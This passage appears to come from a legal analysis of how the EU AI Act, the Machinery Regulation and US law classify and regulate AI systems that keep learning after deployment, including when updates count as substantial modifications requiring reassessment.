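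ICCL has the better argument on the credit score. The Act's definition and recital carry more weight than the guidelines, and neither exempts a method for being old or simple if it learns from data how to judge people. Paragraph 49 is a weaker objection than it seems, because the Commission's examples are averages and other baseline estimates, whereas the credit score weighs several facts about each applicant. The daily updates strengthen the case under paragraph 45, but they shouldn't be decisive. A version with frozen coefficients would also have learned them from data, and it would be strange if a lender could avoid the Act by switching the updates off.

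### What the Court of Justice has been asked

The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission states in paragraph 7 that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines can still shape enforcement. *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, says national authorities are expected to follow the draft guidelines on high-risk systems, which are also non-binding. A lender that relied on paragraph 42 might therefore satisfy its regulator and later lose in court.

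The first questions about the Act to reach the Court came from the Sofia District Court in Bulgaria, and none concerns the meaning of Article 3(1). One case involves a customer who did not pay his phone bills. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision-making* (2025) explains that he objects to the company's automatic method of calculating fees. The 17 questions in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) deal mainly with consumer law and with Article 86 of the Act, on the right to an explanation of certain decisions. They do not address whether the billing software is an AI system. In December 2025, the Court rejected a second reference between the same parties as manifestly inadmissible because it lacked sufficient information, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25,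 YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026).

Case C-245/25, a dispute between two insurers, comes closer to raising the question of what counts as an AI system. An expert witness prepared a report using software that, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026), simulated a road accident from data the expert entered. The Bulgarian court asks whether "high-risk AI system" includes a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence". A high-risk AI system must first be an AI system, so the judges could use the case to interpret the definition, but they may not need to. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, which lists the case as pending, points out that the relevant high-risk category covers tools meant for judicial authorities, and a court-appointed expert is not one. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*,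 doubts that either this case or the phone-bill case can succeed on Article 86, at least for now. Neither case concerns software that learns after deployment.

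## How do other laws define AI, and does learning count?

A legal definition of AI can leave out learning, make it optional or require it. Congress left it out of a definition in the U.S. Code (2024), the official collection of US federal statutes, while the EU made it optional in the AI Act. The EU comes closest to requiring it in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which sets stricter checks for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour".

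| Law | Operative words | Role of learning | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: title 15, section 9401(3) | Systems that predict, recommend or decide "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | None | In force |
| EU: AI Act, Article 3(1) | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Optional | In force; duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU: AI Act, Annex XIV | "AI systems that learn from their environment" | Helps to decide which outside bodies may assess a system | In force since July 2026 |
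| EU: Machinery Regulation, Annex I, Part A | "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions" | Condition for a compulsory outside check, though its meaning is disputed | Applies from 20 January 2027 |

### A US definition that leaves learning out

The first sentence of the US definition covers systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Under the second, AI systems use inputs from machines and people to perceive their environment, "abstract such perceptions into models through analysis in an automated manner", and use the models to formulate options.

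The first sentence is nearly identical to the OECD's 2019 definition. Sun and colleagues traced most regulatory and standards definitions to a few sources, most notably a 2019 OECD paper and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Congress has not adopted the OECD's 2023 revision, which added adaptiveness, so the U.S. Code keeps the older wording.

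The definition comes closest to mentioning learning in its phrase about abstracting perceptions into models, which is a fair description of training. It doesn't specify when the training has to happen. If the running system had to do it, the definition would exclude frozen models, but the text doesn't require this, and training before release fits the words just as well. Expert systems are a harder case because people write their rules by hand instead of deriving them through automated analysis. ISO/IEC count these systems as AI, but a US court might not if it treated the definition's second sentence as a condition every AI system must meet.

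It is less clear that the US definition covers generative AI than that it covers systems that learn. Its list of outputs lacks "content", which the OECD added to its own list in 2023. A lawyer could accurately reply that a language model works by predicting the next word, so its output is a series of predictions, but the OECD evidently thought it worth listing content explicitly.

These doubts matter little for now. The definition applies to one chapter of the U.S. Code, which covers matters such as a national AI advisory committee and the Department of Energy's AI research programme, so a mistake in applying it might send a grant to the wrong project.

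### The machinery category

The Machinery Regulation covers products from chainsaws to industrial robots and replaces a 2006 directive. Manufacturers must show that a product meets essential health and safety requirements before they sell it. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must take part in this assessment for the six categories of higher-risk product listed in Part A of Annex I.

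Four of the six are mechanical, such as vehicle servicing lifts. The other two concern machine learning. Point 5 covers safety components with self-evolving behaviour that manufacturers sell separately. Point 6 covers machines with such a system built in, and requires the outside check only for that system. In both cases, the system has to perform a safety function, meaning that it protects against some risk. A camera that stops a robot when somebody walks too close would qualify.

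*Regulierte Intelligenz* (Gorenflos López, 2025), a presentation for the German machinery association VDMA, describes the three forms the outside check can take. The outside body can examine a sample of the design, and the manufacturer then ensures that production matches it. The body can instead approve the manufacturer's whole quality system or verify each unit. Examining a sample suits a component that no longer learns, because every copy will behave like the one tested, but copies of a component that keeps learning could behave differently within a week of leaving the factory.

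The EU chose the term "self-evolving" partly to avoid defining AI. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, notes that the Machinery Regulation relies instead on autonomy and self-learning. These concepts have not proved as easy to understand from a technical perspective as Mahler expected. Article 3 of the regulation contains 38 definitions, but none for "self-evolving" or "machine learning".

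### A camera that stopped learning before its sale

Suppose a company trains a neural network on a million images to recognise people, freezes the weights, and sells it in a camera that stops a robot. The camera learned everything it can do during training and will not learn any more in use. Whether it falls within point 5 depends on whether its behaviour is "self-evolving".

The ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" suggests that the camera isn't, because its behaviour doesn't evolve during use. Point 5 also mentions "machine learning approaches" separately, and if every trained component were self-evolving, the drafters could have left "self-evolving" out. The same term appears in Annex III, where the manufacturer's risk assessment has to include hazards that might arise during the product's life from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which a frozen camera doesn't have. Mahler's *Navigating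 the Machinery Regulation* similarly describes self-learning as a machine's ability to evolve its behaviour from sensory and other input, though it doesn't discuss frozen components.

The case for including the camera rests on the category's purpose. In recital 54, the European Union justifies the outside check by pointing to "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity". A frozen neural network depends on its training data and is as opaque as one that keeps learning. Recital 55 excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". The camera meets the first half of that description but arguably not the second, because nobody programmed it with rules for recognising a person. Gorenflos López treats the two halves of recital 55 as extremes with many possible gradations between them, and suggests that the European Commission's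 official guide might settle the matter.

Certifiers are already working without the guide. The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* acknowledges that the term has no official definition and adopts a working one. Under that definition, software is self-evolving if it uses machine learning and relies on generalisations from data, whether it is trained before or during operation. This would include the frozen camera. The institute's reading matters in practice because the Danish authorities have designated its certification body to carry out these examinations.

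Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, reaches the same conclusion. It argues that the unpredictability that worries regulators comes from the training process, so freezing a model afterwards doesn't remove it. Its reading would include pre-trained networks, combinations of several trained models, and systems that learned by reinforcement learning and then stopped. Intertek attributes this interpretation to unnamed research and expert opinion. Both organisations earn money from assessing products, so a broad reading brings them more work.

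The narrow reading fits the text better, but it would leave the category almost empty. Intertek estimates that only a small subset of AI applications update themselves in operation, and safety engineers have an obvious reason not to let an emergency stop do so. It seems unlikely that the EU created two of its six strictest categories for products that hardly anyone makes, so the broad reading will probably prevail, at least among the bodies that check products. A cautious manufacturer would get the camera examined either way, because paying for an unnecessary examination is better than risking an unlawful sale.

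The Commission's guide might not arrive in time to help. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that experts approved the first four chapters of the Commission's guide on 5 November 2026. Those chapters cover the security of control systems, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. In October, the editorial group had still not fully approved its draft on AI safety functions. The guide will not be binding even once complete.

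### What the category misses and what it catches by accident

A test based on learning can miss dangerous products that don't learn and catch harmless ones that do. How badly the machinery category fails in these ways depends on which reading prevails.

On the narrow reading, point 5 does not cover risky systems that are frozen. Suppose one camera has fixed weights and fails to detect one person in 10,000, while another keeps learning and fails to detect one in a million. Only the learning camera would need an outside check under point 5, although the fixed one is a hundred times more likely to let the robot hit someone. The fixed camera might still fall within Part B of Annex I, a list of products with somewhat lighter procedures that includes devices for detecting people. It would have to meet the essential safety requirements like any other machine, but the manufacturer might be the only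 one to judge whether it did.

The narrow reading could also catch very simple software. Consider a light barrier in front of a metal press. It measures the brightness s of a beam and stops the press if s falls below 80% of a baseline b. To compensate for dust and an ageing lamp, the software updates the baseline after each reading that doesn't stop the press:

b′ = 0.99b + 0.01s.

With the baseline b at 100 units, the press stops when the reading drops below 80. If somebody leaves a tool partly in the beam all week, dimming it to 90, the baseline settles at 90 and the stopping point falls to 72. Just after someone removes the tool, a hand that lets 75 units of light through no longer stops the press, although it would have on Monday.

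The barrier's behaviour has certainly evolved, but most engineers would probably say that a formula with one adjustable number is not a "machine learning approach". Still, the example suggests that a system can be dangerous even when its mathematics is "trivial". It would be useful for an outside examiner to ask what the baseline could learn from. The words "ensuring safety functions" already exclude most self-tuning software that doesn't need this scrutiny, such as a motor controller that adjusts itself to save electricity.

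The broad reading solves the problem of the frozen camera but also covers more small models. If the barrier's manufacturer had fitted the 80% threshold to recordings of workers' hands, that single number would be a generalisation from data. Under the Danish institute's definition, the barrier could then need an outside check even if nothing in it ever changed. The Commission's exclusions for simple prediction systems would not exempt it, because they concern the AI Act's definition of "AI system", which the Machinery Regulation does not use for point 5.

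Neither reading covers a machine that learns something dangerous outside its safety functions. For example, a robot arm might learn to move parts faster by taking a path closer to the operator. Point 5 does not apply, however much the arm's path planner changes, because the planner's function is productivity, not safety. The manufacturer would have to consider foreseeable changes of this kind in its own risk assessment under Annex III, but an outside body would not necessarily review the result.

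### How the 2026 amendments changed the link with the AI Act

Until July 2026, the AI Act listed EU machinery law in Section A of its Annex I. A high-risk AI system in a machine would have had to meet the requirements of both laws in full, and these did not always match. For example, Mahler notes that the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep data on safety-related decisions for one year, while the AI Act sets a shorter period for a slightly different set of records.

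The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment to the AI Act, moved machinery to Section B, where only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says the aim is to reorganise manufacturers' obligations without eliminating them, and warns that the result will depend on what the delegated acts contain. From January 2027 until those acts apply, manufacturers must follow the existing safety requirements and may rely on standards developed for the AI Act where these are available.

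The amendment kept the words "self-evolving behaviour", which affect more than whether a product needs a third-party assessment. Article 6(1) of the AI Act, which continues to apply to machinery, classifies an AI system as high-risk only if it is a safety component or a product in its own right, and the product needs a third-party assessment under the relevant product law. If the frozen camera isn't self-evolving and no other category requires a third-party assessment, it isn't high-risk under Article 6(1), and the new AI requirements won't apply to it. The camera is clearly an AI system under the AI Act, whose definition makes adaptiveness optional, but the most important duties could still depend on whether it evolves.

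The Omnibus also narrowed the AI Act's definition of "safety component". A component now performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Recital 7 excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation, which seems to describe the robot arm's path planner. But the definition also still covers any component whose failure endangers people, and the planner would seem to meet that test because a failure could swing the arm into an operator. The recital and the definition are hard to reconcile here.

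The Omnibus also gives learning a more modest role in deciding who may assess an AI system. The new Annex XIV of the AI Act contains codes that specify which kinds of AI system an outside body may assess, and one code covers systems that learn from their environment. A body competent to test frozen image classifiers would not automatically be allowed to test one that keeps learning. Because learning is used here to choose a suitable examiner, a risky product does not escape examination just because it doesn't learn after deployment.

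The move to Section B also affects how later changes to machines are regulated. The delegated acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements on subjects such as risk management, record-keeping, post-market monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents. The list of requirements does not include Article 43(4), which covers changes to high-risk systems that continue to learn. Changes to machines instead fall under the Machinery Regulation, which requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification".

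That rule suits physical alterations better than learning. It covers a physical or digital change after sale that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Suppose a camera that learns in use becomes worse at noticing people in dark clothing. The manufacturer planned for the camera to learn but not for this result, so it is arguable whether the change was unplanned. The obvious remedy is to restore the old weights or retrain the model, which requires no new guards or measures to keep the machine stable or strong. The camera could therefore become more dangerous without meeting the definition of a substantial modification.

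## When does a change make an approved high-risk system a new one under the EU AI Act?

An approved high-risk system becomes a new one under the EU AI Act when a change that its provider did not foresee in the original conformity assessment affects its compliance or alters its intended purpose. Such a change is a "substantial modification", and the system then needs a new conformity assessment. Learning after release is not a substantial modification if the provider described and assessed it beforehand.

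### Three questions

The definition of "substantial modification" is in Article 3(23), and its main consequence is in Article 43(4). Together they amount to a short decision procedure:

1. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment? If so, there is no substantial modification.
2. If not, does the change affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems? If so, the system needs a new assessment.
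3. If compliance is unaffected, does the change alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system? If so, the system needs a new assessment. Otherwise it is legally the same system as before.

The requirements in the second question concern risk management, data governance, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies, gives two examples of changes that might affect them. A provider might retrain a system on new data that alters its accuracy for some groups, or add external tools that let it act more independently. On the third question, *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) lists changes of purpose such as using a medical system on a different group of patients, or letting an advisory tool make the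 decisions itself.

None of the questions depends on retraining, so the test can apply however a system's behaviour changes. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as a high-risk use. The CV-ranking tool that came to favour applicants from a few employers could therefore have undergone a substantial modification without being retrained, if the drift was unforeseen and affected its compliance with a requirement such as accuracy.

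Recital 128 of the Act gives a broader version of the test, under which a system becomes new after any change that "may affect" its compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Under Article 3(23), the change must actually affect compliance, and the article prevails if the two conflict. But a provider often can't know whether an update affects compliance without testing it, so the recital is a sensible guide to when testing is necessary.

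The provider usually answers all three questions itself. Under *Article 43*, as published by the European Commission, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including recruitment tools, assess their own products without an outside body. So the vendor of a CV-ranking tool decides whether a change is substantial and, if it is, carries out the new assessment. An authority could disagree later, but only after learning of the change.

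### What a learning system has to document

Article 43(4) contains an exemption for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider had already determined them at the initial conformity assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The July 2026 amendments changed other parts of Article 43, but no change to this paragraph appears in the recital that explains them.

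Point 2(f) of Annex IV requires the documentation to describe in detail the pre-determined changes and the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant. Recital 128 adds that the provider must have assessed the changes as well as determined them, so listing possible changes without testing their effects would not be enough.

The meaning of "pre-determined" is unclear for learning, because a provider can fix the learning procedure in advance but not the weights it will produce. Ferrario and Hatherley take the exemption to cover learning within an "allowed update envelope", where the provider also defines the expected shifts in performance beforehand. This reading seems right, because an exemption that required the provider to predict each set of weights would never apply. The change control plans that US regulators accept for medical devices work in a similar way.

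For the CV-ranking tool, the documentation might specify that:

- the tool updates every night from recruiters' decisions about whom to interview
- the vendor runs each new version on the same 10,000 test applications
- the shortlisting rate for women must be at least 0.9 times the rate for men
- no more than 20% of any shortlist may come from a single former employer
- the software restores the previous version if a new one fails

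With these limits, the exemption would not cover a version that filled its shortlists with candidates from two or three favoured employers. CERRE likewise says that changes must stay within the limits in the risk assessment. But if the vendor hadn't thought of the fourth item, the same drift could pass every test on the list. The vendor might then argue that the drift was a pre-determined result of learning, while an authority might argue that nobody had determined this change in performance in advance.

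Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", and recital 12 refers to "self-learning". Neither phrase fits monthly retraining by engineers well, but Ferrario and Hatherley include periodic retraining in the exemption. The disagreement has little practical effect, because Article 3(23) already excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned, whether or not the system learns. The exemption mainly confirms that learning can count as foreseen even though nobody can predict the individual updates.

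### How a broad first assessment avoids later ones

Foreseen changes do not trigger a new assessment, so a provider can have fewer later assessments by foreseeing more changes at the start. CERRE describes the breadth of the initial assessment as a strategic choice.

Suppose two vendors sell identical recruitment tools. One assesses a single version of its model for recruiting shop assistants. The other's assessment covers 40 occupations, monthly retraining and two alternative underlying models, with performance limits for each combination. If both vendors then make exactly the same changes, retraining their tools and extending them to warehouse staff, the first may need a new assessment, while the second needs none if warehouse work is on its list.

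This is reasonable if the second vendor did the extra testing, but it becomes a loophole if the vendor wrote a long list of possible changes and tested few of them. For a recruitment tool, no outside body has to check the list before the product goes on sale.

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, calls it practically untenable to expect providers to anticipate and analyse every permissible change, especially for generative AI. He also warns that vague rules may encourage firms to exploit ambiguity to avoid reassessment. A conscientious provider may therefore have to reassess its system after a harmless change it failed to predict, while a less scrupulous one may avoid reassessment by describing its planned changes so broadly that they cover nearly anything.

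### Where the test comes from

The EU borrowed the idea from its law on physical products. The Blue Guide, a 2022 Commission notice on how to apply EU product rules, has three criteria for when a modified product counts as new. As CERRE sets them out, all three must hold:

- somebody has modified the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee
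- the nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased
- somebody makes the modified product available or, where relevant, puts it into service

The AI Act differs from this model in two ways. A change counts if it affects compliance or modifies the system's purpose, even if it doesn't increase risk, and CERRE calls this definition "direction-neutral". Article 43(4) also requires a new assessment whether the modified system goes to new customers or stays with its current user.

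Other parts of the Blue Guide make reassessment less burdensome. A provider doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects of the product that the modification doesn't affect, and can treat software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. If an update to the CV-ranking tool changes its accuracy but not its cybersecurity, the vendor could reuse the old security tests.

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of digital products, has a test with the same structure as the AI Act's. A change after release is substantial if it affects compliance with the law's essential requirements or modifies the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed the product. Draft Commission guidance on that law, which CERRE discusses, bases this decision on whether a software update introduces risks that the original assessment did not anticipate. Relevant factors include new routes of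 attack and changes in the likelihood or impact of known risks. CERRE suggests borrowing this method for the AI Act, but not the thresholds, which concern only cybersecurity. For recruitment, this would mean asking whether an update creates a new way to exclude suitable people or makes a known one more likely.

The European Commission has published guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act for manufacturers and developers (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*), but its guidelines on substantial modification under the AI Act are still to come.

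### One recruitment tool, five changes

CERRE illustrates the test with a retailer that buys a tool for screening job applications. The vendor assessed the tool for ranking candidates against a defined set of skills for entry-level shop work. The retailer then also uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. CERRE considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate them, because they alter the tool's purpose, data and functions.

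CERRE then changes one thing about the case at a time but does not decide the results. The last column of the table below gives the most likely answer under the three questions.

| Change | Main ground for calling it substantial | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Promotions, staff records and video analysis | Purpose and compliance | Yes |
| The same tool screens applicants for every job at the company | Purpose | Probably yes |
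| HR periodically retrains it on the last 12 months of applications | Compliance, if results shift between groups | No, if within assessed limits |
| HR changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off | Compliance | No, within settings that the vendor assessed |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | Compliance | Yes, unless the vendor assessed such a replacement |

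Extending the tool to every job involves no technical change, and CERRE finds the law ambiguous when a purpose expands within a single high-risk category such as recruitment. Treating the extension as a change of purpose better fits the reason for having an assessment, because the vendor assessed the tool for entry-level shop work, and a ranking that works for shop assistants may be useless for accountants. One could still argue that there has been no "change to an AI system", only a customer using the product outside its instructions.

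Retraining is the most important case for systems that learn. Suppose that at the initial assessment the tool shortlisted 30% of women and 32% of men, a ratio of 0.94. After retraining on applications of the same kind, it shortlists 27% of women and 34% of men, and the ratio falls to 0.79. The vendor planned the retraining but not this result, so whether the change was foreseen depends on whether "the change" means the act of retraining or its effect on performance. The exemption in Article 43(4) supports reading it as the effect, since the provider must pre-determine changes to the system *and its performance*. On that reading, a promise of regular retraining in the documentation would not cover a shift of this size.

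HR changed the scoring weights through an interface that the vendor supplied, which is good evidence that the vendor foresaw adjustments but weaker evidence that it assessed the settings HR chose. An interface with three sliders, each running from 0 to 100, allows 101³ combinations, slightly over a million. The vendor could deal with this by testing the extremes and blocking settings that fail.

A replacement model is harder to fit within the learning exemption. CERRE mentions the exemption as one possible way to avoid a new assessment, but a system doesn't "automatically" adapt when its vendor installs a different model. The vendor would do better to argue that it foresaw the swap. It could do this even for a model that does not exist yet by specifying the tests a replacement must pass. Average accuracy would be a poor choice as the only test because Usama and Qadir found that it can stay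 nearly steady while many individual answers change, and in recruitment each of those answers might decide someone's application.

A vendor might first try the new model on a random 5% of applicants. CERRE points out that this could count either as research on a future version or as deployment of a modified system. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 allows such tests on high-risk systems under a separate procedure, with safeguards that include a testing plan, registration, supervision by the authorities and participants' informed consent. A vendor that skips this procedure would struggle to claim that the 5% were only part of an experiment, because the new model affected their chances of a job.

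In the variants where the retailer makes the change, a substantial modification would also make the retailer the provider of the modified system, with a provider's duties.

### A hospital where nobody touched the failing system

All the recruitment cases involve a change to the system under examination. CERRE's second case shows how a system can get worse without one. A hospital uses four high-risk systems from different vendors, each with its own conformity assessment:

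- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications before an operation.
- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic during the operation, taking A's rating into account.
- System C monitors patients on the ward and alerts staff if they deteriorate. It uses tighter alert thresholds for patients whom A rated high-risk and looser ones for the rest, to limit false alarms.
- System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from C's estimates.

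A's provider recalibrates its model on a larger and more recent set of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The provider had declared this kind of update in advance. But B and C may now receive ratings outside the range their vendors validated them for, and C may perform worse.

Suppose the old version of A estimated a 12% risk of complications for a 78-year-old, and the new version, more accurately, estimates 8%. If A rates patients above 10% as high-risk, this patient moves to the low-risk group. C then waits for a heart rate of 130 instead of 110 before alerting a nurse, so the improvement in A delays the warning. C's vendor chose the looser threshold when the low-risk group contained mostly younger people, who can tolerate a faster pulse.

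Under the three questions, none of the systems has been substantially modified. A changed, but its provider foresaw the change, and A still meets its requirements. C may no longer be accurate enough, but nobody changed C, and Article 3(23) requires a change to the AI system. C's vendor may not know about A's update, since CERRE finds that the Act has few rules on how firms should notify one another of modifications.

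One solution would be to treat the whole surgical pathway as a single AI system, which would make the update to A a change to the pathway. But nobody assessed the pathway as a whole, so there is no record of what anyone foresaw for it and no baseline for comparison. CERRE asks where the modification should be located and who should be responsible for it, but answers neither question. Duties to monitor products after release might reveal the problem, but Article 43(4)'s trigger for a new conformity assessment would still be missing.

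### Does the Act contain a theory of identity?

Ferrario argues that the AI Act implicitly defines when a high-risk system remains the same system as it changes. On this reading, the conformity assessment records what the system is for and what counts as working properly, monitoring checks that both still hold, and a substantial modification legally ends the old system and begins a new one. Recital 128 partly supports this reading, since it refers to the result of such a change as "a new AI system".

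Ferrario compares the Act with a philosophical account of artefacts that he adapted to AI. On this account, a system at one time is identical to a system at a later time if three things are the same:

- its function, meaning what its makers designed it to do
- its trustworthiness profile, meaning the requirements it has to satisfy, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability
- its trustworthiness level, meaning how well it satisfies them overall

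Ferrario's main example is a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints, and introduces explanations of what would have changed a patient's priority. Hospital engineers make further modifications. Accuracy stays stable, but the explanations for different patients become so alike that doctors can't use them when talking with families. The provider insists the system is the same, but many clinicians want a full reassessment. Because both the system's profile and its level have changed, Ferrario concludes that the original system has probably ceased to exist, unless the provider determined the changes in advance.

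The three legal questions would probably give the same result more simply, because nobody foresaw the useless explanations and they affect compliance with the transparency requirement. The philosophical account is more helpful when a system learns so slowly that no single step seems substantial.

Ferrario and Hatherley express the trustworthiness level at time t as

T(t) = L(m(t)),

where m(t) is the set of measurements at that time and L sorts them into a small number of levels. In their simplest example, accuracy is the only measurement, with boundaries between levels at 0.68 and 0.9. Suppose a system starts at 0.95 and loses 0.001 every night. A rule that compared each version with the previous one would never notice a problem, because the difference is always tiny. Under the rule based on levels, the system changes level on the 51st night, when accuracy falls to 0.899.

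The two rules treat a series of small changes differently. Each version can be "nearly the same as" the one before while the last is very different from the first. But if each version is "at the same level as" the one before, the last must also be at the same level as the first, so small changes can't cross a boundary unnoticed.

The Act provides some of this protection because it judges compliance against a fixed standard, not against the system's previous version. If a system must be at least 90% accurate, an update that takes it below 90% affects compliance, however small the update is. But Article 3(23) refers to "a change", so a provider could argue that authorities must judge each nightly update separately. Ferrario also finds that the Act lacks a precise way to quantify overall levels of trustworthiness. Without such a measure, nobody can identify which nightly update made a slowly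 drifting system non-compliant.

With levels, a system could fall from 0.99 to 0.91 and stay in the top level, although its error rate would have risen ninefold. Ferrario's criterion also requires the *same* level, so a system that improved from 0.89 to 0.91 would become a new one and might need reassessment. He would also combine several measurements into one score, so a temporary decline in one could be tolerable if the others stayed high. That suits a general judgment of quality better than it suits the Act, whose requirements apply separately. Faster or more accurate rankings shouldn't make up for a recruitment tool treating women less fairly.

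CERRE proposes a more practical remedy, which is to check periodically whether small updates have together amounted to a substantial modification. It offers this as a possible safeguard alongside its main recommendation that routine updates should normally stay outside the rule, and it acknowledges the extra burden. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, and all three would benefit from lenient treatment of routine updates. Still, periodically comparing the system with the version originally assessed would catch the slow decline from 0.95, which Article 3(23) does not clearly do.

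The identity theory is only partly convincing as a description of the law. Under the Act, two systems could undergo exactly the same change and only one would become "new", because the other's provider had written the change down beforehand. That is a sensible way to decide whether a system needs another assessment, but a strange way to decide whether it is still the same system. "New AI system" is therefore probably best understood as a legal device for requiring another assessment.

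Ferrario's second argument is more practical. The Act has no test for whether two stand-alone systems are the same at a given moment. In his emergency example, the provider has licensed the system to twelve institutions. If each copy learned from its own patients, there could be twelve different systems under one name within a year, and authorities who found a fault in one would not know whether to withdraw the other eleven.

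### When the rules start, and which systems escape them

The duties for high-risk systems have not yet started to apply, so no authority has had to answer the three questions in an actual case. The July 2026 amendments set two dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products under the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

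The European Union attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, so Article 43, which is in the fifth, has technically applied since 2 August 2026. But it cannot cover any system until the rules that classify systems as high-risk also apply.

Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date only if they undergo "significant changes in their designs" after that date. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. The Act's bans on certain practices apply regardless of a system's age.

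A recruitment tool that reaches the market in November 2027 could remain outside the high-risk rules for years, while a rival launched in January 2028 would have to comply at once. The amendments widened this exemption by clarifying that it applies to a "type and model". If one unit was lawfully on the market before the cutoff date, the company can keep selling others as long as the design stays the same.

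It is unclear whether learning counts as a significant change in design. Under recital 177 of the original Act, a significant change is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. That doesn't solve the problem, because an older system never had an initial conformity assessment under the Act, so there is no official record of which changes its provider foresaw. Read literally, the exemption for learning in Article 43(4) could not apply either, since it depends on what the provider determined at that assessment.

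The argument for counting learning as a design change is that a trained model's weights largely determine what it does. If the weights change enough, only the software's name and structure remain from the old design. Exempting such a system would also reward providers for releasing it early and letting it develop under the old rules.

"Design" ordinarily refers to what the makers decided: the model's architecture, the data it learns from, the procedure for updating it and the goal of that procedure. A tool that updates itself every night as its makers intended is following its design, even if its rankings are different a year later. On this reading, which fits the words better, a new data source, a replacement model or a different training goal would change the design, but ordinary learning under the original procedure would not.

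Awkwardly, that reading would bring a frozen system under the Act if its vendor replaced the model in 2028, but not a system whose behaviour had changed just as much through learning. The type-and-model rule makes this worse if the vendor gives each new customer the latest weights. A copy sold in 2030 might then behave quite differently from the copy that qualified for the exemption in 2027, and the vendor could still say that the design had not changed.

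Official guidelines could settle some of these points, but the Commission does not appear to have published any on substantial modification by early December 2026. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, report that the draft released in May covers only whether a system is high-risk, and that guidance on compliance will follow. That draft came more than three months after its February deadline. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) carries a notice that it is meant to gather feedback before a final version. In June, CERRE described the guidelines on substantial modification as still under development.

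Under the amendments, the Commission should have supporting measures ready "in due time" for the new dates. Vendors of recruitment tools need the guidelines well before December 2027, because the initial assessment is when they can list the changes they foresee.

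## How do medical device rules treat a model that keeps learning?

Medical device rules let a model keep learning if the manufacturer described the changes in advance and someone with authority accepted the plan. The AI Act's exemption for pre-determined changes in Article 43(4) follows the same principle, but a vendor of recruitment software usually assesses its own list of future changes, while a manufacturer of diagnostic software usually needs a regulator or an outside body to accept its plan.

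The US has the more developed system. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed the idea for AI in 2019, Congress wrote it into law in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024.

### Why the definition of AI matters little

US law defines a medical device mainly by its purpose. Software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, whether it uses a neural network or a table of fixed values. Software that only handles a hospital's administration is not a device, even if it keeps learning.

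A manufacturer's duty to go back to FDA after changing a device doesn't depend on the technique either. Many devices reach the market through a "510(k)" clearance, which requires showing that the product is substantially equivalent to an existing one (the predicate). The manufacturer then needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for any major change in intended use. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, and a change that affects their safety or effectiveness generally requires a supplementary application. Retraining a model can trigger these requirements, just as using a new material in a hip implant can.

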